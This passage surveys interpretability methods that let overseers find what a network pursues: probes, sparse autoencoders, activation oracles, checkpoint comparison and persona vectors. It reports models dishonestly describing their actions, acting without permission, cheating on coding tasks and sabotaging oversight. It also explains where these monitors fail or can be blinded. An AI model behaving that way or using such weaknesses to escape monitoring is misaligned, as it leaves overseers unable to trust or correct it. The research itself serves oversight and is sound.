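An overseer can read from the path channels what the network is about to do, often many moves ahead, but not why its plans end where they do. To find out why, the overseer has to trace what starts the backward path, which in this network is a set of kernels that respond to targets. Targets appear in the input as red pixels, so the overseer could conclude that plans end at red squares, but would then need to know what is red in the environment, as with the mouse that looked for yellow. The researchers knew the rules of the game, so they could label these squares as targets at once.

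The mechanism also showed that the network usually takes short routes because their two ends normally meet first. The path channels do not record how long a route is. This would be hard to tell from ordinary play, because the network loses 0.1 points for every step, and one that compared lengths would also favour short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 13 and 7 moves and set the hidden state so that both were two squares from complete. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

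Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the network as pursuing a learned value that differs harmlessly from the training reward. They suspect that the critic estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would let it account for the penalty on each step. If so, a route's length affects the value output but does not affect which route the network chooses. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the path channels, since it comes mainly from one specially built level and a guess about the critic.

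### Where the network chooses its actions

An overseer who knows the order of computation also has some idea where to look for an objective. In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose expected to find it in the middle or later layers of their maze-solving networks. A network has to locate things in the maze before it can select a route, so its early layers probably handle perception. Their probe results for the mazes were consistent with this, but they call the assumption "far too coarse" for more complicated models.

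Knowing the architecture excludes little. In a network of 60 layers, ignoring the first 20 leaves 40, which also contain the model's knowledge of the world and everything else it uses to act. Many architectures also have connections that carry earlier results past later layers, so a fact can be present in a late layer without affecting the choice of action.

The distinction between early and late layers does not apply to the Sokoban network. Each round of computation feeds the last layer's output back into the first, and Bush and colleagues could read the plan about equally well from each of the network's three layers.

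Looking for the place that most influences behaviour could also mislead an overseer. Four channels in the last layer spread the chosen action across the whole board, where the network's final stage reads it. Editing them changed the action 99.7% of the time, more than any other edit that Taufeeque and colleagues tried. But these channels hold only the next move, so an overseer who stopped there would have found almost none of the target information.

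A search process is also hard to find without knowing what form it takes. Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that any search needs: a way to represent states, a model of which state follows from which action, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing the final plan. Familiar search programs keep these parts separate. Someone looking for a search like MuZero's would have missed the one in the Sokoban network, which has no list of scored candidate plans. Its model of movement is in the extension kernels, and its plans tend to continue straight on because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns.

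Bush and colleagues succeeded partly because they used a looser definition of planning, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions. They also had to guess which facts the plan would consist of. The architecture made this easier because each square of the board has its own place in the hidden state, whereas a language model's hidden state has no comparable layout.

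Researchers could practise on networks that are known to search. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* suggested training such networks on games such as chess with changeable rules. Simple habits would probably not be enough to play these games very well, so a strong player would have to contain a search process. Researchers could vary the objective of that search.

### Several explanations for one network

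Even a network small enough to examine completely can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

The first step was to search for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. The search found 85 that made no errors. On average, the units in each circuit could be read as logical steps in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

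They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for units that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested candidate units with causal interventions. For example, to test whether some units represent "A or B", the researcher runs the network on inputs (0, 0) but replaces those units' activations with the ones they have on (0, 1). In the algorithm, this changes "A or B" from 0 to 1 and leaves "both" at 0, so the answer should change from 0 to 1. The match is perfect if the network's answer after every such replacement is the one the algorithm gives. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to units.

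The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. These are toy networks, and many of the explanations differ only in where in the network they place the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it.

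The choice is wider still if an algorithm's steps may correspond to complicated combinations of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on these combinations, every algorithm that gives the same answers as a network matches it perfectly under intervention. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that the algorithm's steps fit the network's order of computation. The architecture therefore rules out some algorithms, but few that anyone would propose for a large network.

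This matters most to an overseer when two possible objectives agree on all the inputs under study. If the cheese is always in the corner of the maze, "find the cheese and go there" and "find the corner and go there" produce the same moves. Under the theorem's assumptions, both would pass the intervention test on the same mouse.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such matches are easy to find in practice. Their test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map between activations and this step, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were still random. It also matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, although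 that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

Restricting the map to linear combinations removed this problem, because the match was then close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some information does not seem to be stored that way. In the text mazes that Arghal and colleagues studied, for example, a non-linear probe recovered nearly twice as many squares as a linear one. An overseer who allows only linear maps, to avoid finding an objective that isn't there, may therefore miss part of the real one.

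The Sokoban results are fairly safe from this objection. Taufeeque and colleagues used single channels with no fitted map, traced the weights connecting them, and correctly predicted what the network would do in situations that never arose in training. Other descriptions of the network may also fit, but they would have to make the same predictions to be as useful. No general method guarantees such results for an arbitrary network, and in the worst case a network could, in theory, contain behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

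## Reading target information from activations

Most networks' activations are less conveniently laid out than the Sokoban network's. An overseer usually starts by training probes on the activations to find out whether they encode the position of the cheese or of an off-switch.

### The probing procedure

Probing takes five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and save the activations of one layer each time.
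2. Label each input with the fact of interest, such as whether the cheese is in the upper half of the maze.
3. Fit a simple predictor that takes the activations and returns the label.
4. Test the predictor on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Do the same with an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights, and compare the scores.

The most common probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a layer has two activations, 0.9 and 0.2, and the probe has weights of 4 and −1 and a constant of −2. Then z = 3.6 − 0.2 − 2 = 1.4, and the probe gives a probability of about 80% that the cheese is in the upper half. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights to match its probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, without changing the network's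 own weights.

The test on new inputs matters because layers are large. A linear probe on the layer that Mini and colleagues examined has 32,768 weights, one per activation. With only 1,500 mazes to fit, it can match almost any set of labels, even random ones, so only its score on new mazes shows whether it has found a real pattern in the activations.

Even then, the new inputs may share a feature with the old ones that reveals the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of a language model, each to keep one of five secret words. Linear probes could identify the word almost perfectly, even from activations on unrelated requests. But the probes were fitted and tested on examples from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the training left a lasting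 trace in the activations, not that a copy was using its word while it answered an unrelated request.

### Cheese, corner and random weights

In 2023, Colognese and Jose's maze experiments gave an early demonstration of how probes might reveal a target. They compared three networks of the same design: one that seeks cheese, one that seeks the top-right corner, and one with random weights. They used two kinds of probe to look for the cheese's position in most of each network's convolutional layers.

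A *full-image probe* reads a whole layer, or some of its channels, and predicts a coordinate, such as how far to the right the cheese is. A *convolutional probe* reads the activations at a single position in the layer's grid and predicts whether the cheese is there. In a layer with 128 channels, each 16 by 16, a full-image probe has 32,768 weights and gets one example per maze, while a convolutional probe has 128 weights and gets 256 examples per maze. The convolutional probe is therefore much less likely to fit accidental patterns.

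A convolutional probe's score is the share of its answers that are correct. The cheese occupies about one position in 256, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time. The score is therefore informative only if positions with cheese, as a group, get the same weight as positions without it. Guessing then scores 0.5, which is the baseline Colognese and Jose used.

Colognese and Jose reasoned that a cheese-seeker needs the cheese's position to choose its moves and a corner-seeker does not. They therefore expected the cheese-seeker to score higher than the other two networks in the middle and later layers, where they thought the choice of action would happen, and it did. Scores from the convolutional probes were highest in the early and middle layers. They suggest that early layers pick out paths, middle layers locate objects, and later layers hold more abstract features,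 such as "go left", that do not belong to any one position in the maze.

The untrained network also scored above 0.5. Even with random weights, a convolution computes a weighted sum of the colours around each square. This sum is different for a patch with cheese than for an empty corridor, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The network also has connections that add earlier results to later ones, and the scores jumped at the layers where this happens. A score above 0.5 therefore shows only that some information from the image has survived up to that layer. Training's contribution is the difference between the trained network's score and the untrained network's.

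In a second experiment, Colognese and Jose put the cheese-seeker in mazes that contained both a cheese and a red gem, placed at random. They predicted high scores for the cheese and the mouse in the middle and later layers, and low scores for the gem, which the network had no reason to track. The results matched their predictions. However, the gem was harder than the cheese to detect even in the input image, so its low scores might have reflected a weakness of the probes.

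Two comparisons make this less likely. The mouse was even harder to detect in the image, yet the probes found it easily in later layers. The gem's scores were also about the same in the cheese-seeker as in the untrained network. The method still worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem. Colognese and Jose present the work as initial exploration rather than rigorous analysis, and it covers a handful of small networks in one kind of environment.

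### A detector built from probe scores

Colognese and Jose then turned the second experiment into a simple objective detector. An overseer has trained a network to seek cheese and worries that it may be seeking the gem instead. Probes trained on the 1,500 one-step examples described earlier score each object. If the gem scores higher than the cheese, the overseer predicts that the network is pursuing the gem and shuts it down. Because each trial lasts only one step, the overseer can decide before the mouse reaches anything.

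In the demonstration, the cheese scored higher in the middle and later layers, so the rule correctly let the network run. But probes cannot distinguish seeking from avoiding, so the rule would wrongly shut down a mouse that avoids the gem and wrongly pass one that avoids the cheese. The overseer also has to list the possible targets in advance, and a network that sought some third object could score low on both cheese and gem.

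The detector would probably also miss a corner-seeker, and probing for the corner would not help, because all the networks represent it. A corner-seeker uses neither the cheese nor the gem, so its scores should be close to those of an untrained network, which would be higher for cheese because cheese is easier to detect in the image. If an untrained network scored 0.70 for cheese and 0.60 for the gem, this rule would classify a corner-seeker with similar scores as a cheese-seeker. Subtracting the untrained network's scores would leave about zero for both objects, so the overseer would know that neither explained the mouse's behaviour.

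### Decoding a language model's map

Language models have no grid of activations that matches the maze, so Arghal and colleagues had to probe for one square at a time. They recorded activations from three layers of GPT-OSS-20B at the end of the prompt and again just after the model finished reasoning. Their probe took an activation and a square's coordinates, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the maze. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

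Non-linear probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of squares correctly across maze sizes. Linear probes did much worse, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. However, the design of the probes could explain much of the gap. A linear probe scores a square by adding one term that depends on the activation to another that depends on the square's coordinates. Moving from one square to another therefore changes the score for "goal" by the same amount in every maze, wherever the goal is. The probe could not locate the goal even if two of the activations were the goal's coordinates. When the researchers probed for the number of steps to the goal, which does not involve a choice of square, linear probes did nearly as well as non-linear ones, with an average error after reasoning of 3.1 steps compared with 2.7.

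The probes found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on maze size, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, so the decoded maps were blurry. The probes were worse at finding walls. The maps' accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, perhaps because it no longer needed the whole layout once it had settled on a move.

If the map reflects what the model acts on, the model's moves should make sense on it. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the map. More than half of the model's apparent mistakes were also optimal on it, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to an inaccurate representation of the maze.

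The moves on which the map and the true maze disagree are the most informative, but they give weaker support. If the map's errors were the model's own, those moves should mostly fit the map. The published rates imply that in 7-by-7 mazes only about 1.3% of all moves were optimal on the map but not in the true maze, while 8.6% were optimal in the true maze but not on the map. In 15-by-15 mazes the figures were about 12.8% and 13.1%. In small mazes, most of the map's errors probably came from the probe, and the model was acting on better information than the probe had recovered. In large mazes, it is hard to tell whether the errors came from the probe or the model. Considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal made the maps fit more of the model's moves, but it also lets more moves count as correct.

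An overseer who relied on these maps would have missed the model's attraction to useless keys, because "key" was not one of the probe's five possible outputs. The attraction showed up only in behaviour. In one test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without the key (71% against 76%). When the key did open a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time, so it could also use a key as a means of reaching the goal.

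The researchers made each plan decoder predict the next ten moves at once, because a decoder that predicted one move at a time could have continued a pattern such as "right, right, right" without finding any plan in the activations. They also compared decoders of different sizes. A medium-sized decoder did best, whereas the largest should have done best if the decoders were solving the maze themselves.

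Reasoning raised accuracy in decoding the next move by 25 percentage points, but for sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The best decoder got the first seven moves right in 3.8% of cases, compared with 0.006% for guessing among four directions. Guessing is a weak baseline, because a decoder that detected only that the goal was up and to the right could choose between those two directions each time. If both were equally likely at every step, it would get the first move right 50% of the time and the first seven 0.8% of the time.

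### From presence to use

All these results concern what is present in the activations. A target matters to an overseer because the network uses it to choose actions, and a probe cannot establish that. A small invented network shows why. It has four activations, each of which is +1 if the cheese is up the upper corridor and −1 if it is along the right-hand one. The network's score for going up is

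a₁ + a₂ + a₃,

and it goes up if the score is positive and right otherwise. Nothing reads a₄. A probe on any of the four activations would predict the cheese's position perfectly. The table shows what happens when the cheese is up the upper corridor and a researcher reverses some of the activations.

| Reversed activations | Score | Move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Up |
| a₄ | 3 | Up |
| a₁ | 1 | Up |
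| a₁, a₂ and a₃ | −3 | Right |

Reversing a₄ has no effect because the network doesn't use it. The network does use a₁, but reversing it doesn't change the move either, because a₂ and a₃ outweigh it. If an intervention doesn't change the move, the fact may therefore be unused at that point, or other copies may compensate for the change. Here the score distinguishes the two cases, because reversing a₁ lowers it and reversing a₄ doesn't.

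The clearest successful intervention was on the maze network. Mini and colleagues took channel 55, one of the eleven that track the cheese, and set a single activation to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This also showed that the mouse seeks what the channel marks rather than avoiding it, which the probe-based detector could not show.

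They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to a square. For a path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. At those rates, the mouse would complete a path of ten moves without a mistake only 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively, though it can recover from mistakes. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

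A hand-picked value such as +5.5 may also be larger than anything the network normally produces, and the edit would then show what the channel can do rather than what it usually does. Swapping in activations from other mazes avoids this problem, but a broader test of such swaps gave weaker support than the earlier test at junctions. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26% when its place was random. Swapping eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.60% and 0.54% respectively. Most of the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels therefore remained when the cheese was in the same place.

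The same researchers built a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In most of the mazes they inspected, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. They also built a vector from a maze altered so that the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this second vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

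These edits seem to have changed the network's information about where the cheese was, while its tendency to go to cheese remained in the later layers that use this information. An overseer could use such an edit to control where the mouse goes in a particular maze. To give the mouse a different objective, the overseer would have to change how the later layers respond to the cheese's position, and nobody in this study located that part of the network.

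Arghal and colleagues tested interventions on a model's activations in a grid world. They made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs in which no move was best in both mazes and the model moved correctly in each. While the model processed one maze, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. The model's move never changed in 456 runs with a single layer replaced, either at the token positions where the probes had read the map or at those of the maze text itself.

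The null result at the maze text is the more instructive one, because the model must read the maze to solve it. Other copies of the information probably made up for the change, as with a₁ in the small network. The probes had read the map just before the reasoning began. The information there could also have been unused, like a₄, because the model can consult the maze in the prompt again while it reasons.

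Replacing the activations at all layers at once did change the model's move. Disruption alone doesn't explain the change, because the move stayed the same in 144 control runs where the same move was best in both mazes. But replacing every layer's activations at the maze text is almost the same as showing the model the other maze. The result confirms that the model uses its input, but gives little information about where or in what form the model stores the goal.

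Differences in architecture probably explain much of the contrast. The maze network passes its image through 15 convolutional layers in sequence, so an edit halfway through affects everything after it. In a transformer, by the time a researcher replaces the activations in layer 15, later positions have already picked up information about the original maze from earlier layers.

### Searching without naming the fact first

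A probe can only look for facts that someone has thought of and labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* postpones the naming. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector a from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and the strengths f₁, f₂, … vary with the input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with as few non-zero strengths as possible, and needs no labels. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this method extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

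For each input, a sparse autoencoder returns a short list of numbered features with their strengths, such as feature 17 at 2.0 and feature 204 at 0.5. The overseer then has to work out what the features mean, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly. If all the inputs that activate feature 17 show cheese in the upper half of a maze, the overseer has found a candidate target without suspecting cheese beforehand. However, the set of features can have unpredictable gaps, and a target may have no feature of its own. Even a well-labelled feature shows only that something is present, so the overseer still has to change the feature's strength and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

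An *activation oracle* takes questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the language model under study. The question contains placeholder symbols, and after an early layer of the oracle they add an activation vector v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|.

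The added vector has the direction of v but the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the oracle receives a vector of length 10. The oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers without adjustment, but it receives no information about the length of v. In the two-unit thermostat described earlier, the activations are 3 and 0 at 17 degrees and 10 and 0 at 10 degrees. Both point in the same direction, so an oracle could not distinguish the two temperatures. A language model has thousands of activations per layer, so their direction can carry much more information.

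The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the place an activation came from. It returns a written answer to whatever the overseer asks. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle reported both the secret word and what the model was trying to do. An overseer still has to think of a question, but asking "what is the model trying to do?" assumes much less about the target than building a labelled dataset of cheese positions.

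An oracle's fluent answer may not be based on the information the overseer cares about. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes one way this happens, *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers the text near the activation and paraphrases it. In the grid world, for example, an oracle might reconstruct the prompt's maze and report the goal marked there, which would tell the overseer nothing beyond what the prompt already contained. The same study found that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles confidently invented details when asked for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce these problems with better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal.

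Text inversion cannot explain all the successes. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle recovered some of the facts, though most of its answers were wrong. It also tends to answer even when it has little evidence. Galke Poech (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* that agreement among twenty sampled answers was the most reliable measure of confidence for free-text answers.

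Training the oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle less likely to report what that model is hiding. When Bersia and Gaintseva did this with one group of their secret-keeping models, the rate at which the oracle named the secret word fell from 94% to 35%. These oracles could still name other models' words much more often, and probes could still find the missing word in the oracles' own activations. The oracle may learn to leave a concept out of its answers if that concept is present throughout training. An overseer who retrained the oracle on each new checkpoint would risk causing this.

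Oracles also need training questions with known answers, but for most activations nobody knows the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which avoids this requirement. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations small. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

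The result is a few paragraphs of text, and researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. Few people would have thought to train a probe for that idea, but the descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English and the answers had not.

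The training does not ensure that the descriptions are true, and they often contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means.

One of these checks tested whether the model used what the description reported. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at the line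 break. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

Unlike the goal in the grid world, this target was not in the prompt. Changing it in one place, at one layer, changed the outcome only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several words, or have been altered in the translation into text and back.

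## Comparing a model with itself over the course of training

The methods in the previous section examine one saved copy of a model. A developer with access throughout training can also compare copies saved at different times. Someone who has only the fully trained mouse can see that it runs to the corner, but the developer can test earlier checkpoints in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and find out when that behaviour began.

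If the change lasts, the developer can find it with few tests. With 1,000 checkpoints, they test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests narrow the change to the gap between two neighbouring checkpoints. The developer kept the training data in order, so they know which mazes the mouse met in that gap. Training-data attribution usually has to estimate an example's effect on a whole run, but here the developer can resume training from the last checkpoint before the change, leave out the suspect mazes and see whether the habit still forms. A gradual change would be harder to locate because it would be spread over many checkpoints.

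In September 2026, OpenAI made a coarser comparison of this kind, using only the behaviour of two versions of a model. The company's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and hopes to start new rounds of reinforcement learning from the same base model.

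### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

To compare the insides of two checkpoints, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and averages the difference in their activations:

d = average over inputs x of [h_late(x) − h_early(x)],

where h(x) stands for the activations of one layer on input x. Here is an invented example with three activations and two mazes.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Difference |
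|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.4, 1.0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.8) |
| Maze 2 | (0.4, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, 1.0, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.6) |
| Average | (0.7, 0.7, 0.25) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.95) | (0, 0, 0.7) |

The third activation rose in both mazes, so the researcher would examine it first. They could break d into the features of a sparse autoencoder, or add d to the model's activations and see how its behaviour changes.

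Subtracting an early checkpoint's activations from a late one's makes sense only if each activation serves the same purpose in both. Two networks that started from different random weights might store the same fact in different places. The problem is milder for two checkpoints from the same run, because the late one developed from the early one in small steps, but it gets worse the more training separates them.

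The average can also miss a change of objective. Suppose an activation is +1 when the cheese is in the upper corridor and −1 when it is in the right-hand one, and training gradually makes the activation track the corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese and the corner are each in the upper corridor in half the mazes, the average activation is 0 both before and after the change. The change shows only in mazes where the two are in different corridors. For example, when the cheese is up and the corner is to the right, the activation falls from +1 to −1. But an overseer would separate out these mazes only if they already suspected that the model had started tracking the corner.

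The opposite error is to find changes that don't matter. Fine-tuning a model on medical advice will strengthen medical features, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by fine-tuning a second copy on harmless data from the same field and measuring the difference between the two fine-tuned copies. If the third activation in the table, which rose by 0.7, had risen by 0.5 in the harmless copy, only 0.2 of the rise would be due to the advice being bad.

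Sometimes the method of comparison creates an apparent difference between models. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the earlier model, training appears to have added that feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most such features in a standard crosscoder were suspect, because the penalty that keeps features sparse can shrink a direction to zero even when the earlier model has the feature. A different sparsity rule may avoid this.

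### Measuring movement towards a trait

An overseer who knows which change to worry about can measure it directly. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". To find the vector for "evil", the researcher has the model answer questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be harmless, then subtracts the average activations of the harmless answers from those of the evil ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this requires only a description of the trait in words, and it lists monitoring as one use of the vectors.

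If v is the persona vector, the movement towards the trait between two checkpoints is d · v / |v|. With v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the model in the table moved by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when persona vectors first appear. *Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before the *post-training* that turns it into an assistant. The researchers took 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and had each one write 100 passages per trait. They used another model to remove passages that were incoherent or did not show the trait. They then built a vector from the rest and added it to OLMo's activations to see whether the trait became stronger in answers to neutral prompts.

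This worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Earlier checkpoints could not write well enough for the method, so the traits may have had directions even sooner. "Evil" reached full strength after about 12 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The vectors kept changing after that. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished assistant, so the early and late vectors must share something that matters for behaviour. The steering result is better evidence of this than the cosine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects to drawing conclusions from the similarity between successive checkpoints without first working out how similar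 they would be by chance.

A persona vector detects a trait, but its presence alone is no cause for alarm. A model trained on a lot of fiction can write a villain's lines, so it has an "evil" direction whether or not it ever behaves that way. It is more useful to track how far the model's ordinary answers move in that direction. Post-training did not remove the "evil" or "sycophantic" direction in OLMo. Adding either vector had less effect after the stage that trains on comparisons between better and worse answers, but it still had some.

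### Features that track emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of an unwanted change in training is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects, and compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

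Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. For each feature, they measured how much its average strength on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 most promising. They then added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models, and found ten that could both cause and suppress misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

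The feature also responded to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They propose using such features as an early-warning system.

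Each result came from a separate finished model, not from a stage of one training run. The experiment therefore shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it rises earlier in training, though that is plausible. A model with a raised feature and a misalignment score of 0% might also be harmless. But in a separate result, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test even though the feature had risen, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

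Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they knew about the misbehaviour in advance, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models separated by only a brief period of fine-tuning. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor reading that list might have spotted them, but identifying which features caused the misbehaviour still required the prompts.

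*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* takes its persona directions from a model before it became misaligned. This is useful for an overseer, who has to decide what to monitor before anything goes wrong.

Like a persona vector, the toxic persona feature detects a trait. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature reduced accuracy. An overseer can learn from these readings what kind of character the model is drawing on, but not what outcome the model is steering towards, because a malicious character could want almost anything.

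An overseer who catches this kind of change can undo it with little extra training. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced a model's misalignment score to almost zero, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some comparisons don't require investigators to suspect anything specific beforehand. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of its fine-tuned copy on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They then translated the average difference into the words the model associates with it, and added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

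For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke, the altered model wrote about tripling your risk to raise your returns. Another model was trained only on number sequences that happened to give it a preference for cats, and the first word to appear was "cat".

To find out how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. It had to work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned for, and it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. Agents that could only prompt the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Under stricter grading that required specific details, the figures were 30% and 1%.

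That is a large advantage for internal access, but the agents recovered mostly the topic of the training data. Minder and colleagues call this the "finetuning objective", which is a training objective rather than an internal one. The topic would be useful to an outside auditor, but a developer already knows it.

The traces also seem to be a side effect of very uniform data. If every training text is about baking, the model can predict the texts slightly better by always favouring baking, even when the input gives no reason to. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between it and the original model, and replacing it with the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, but two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text.

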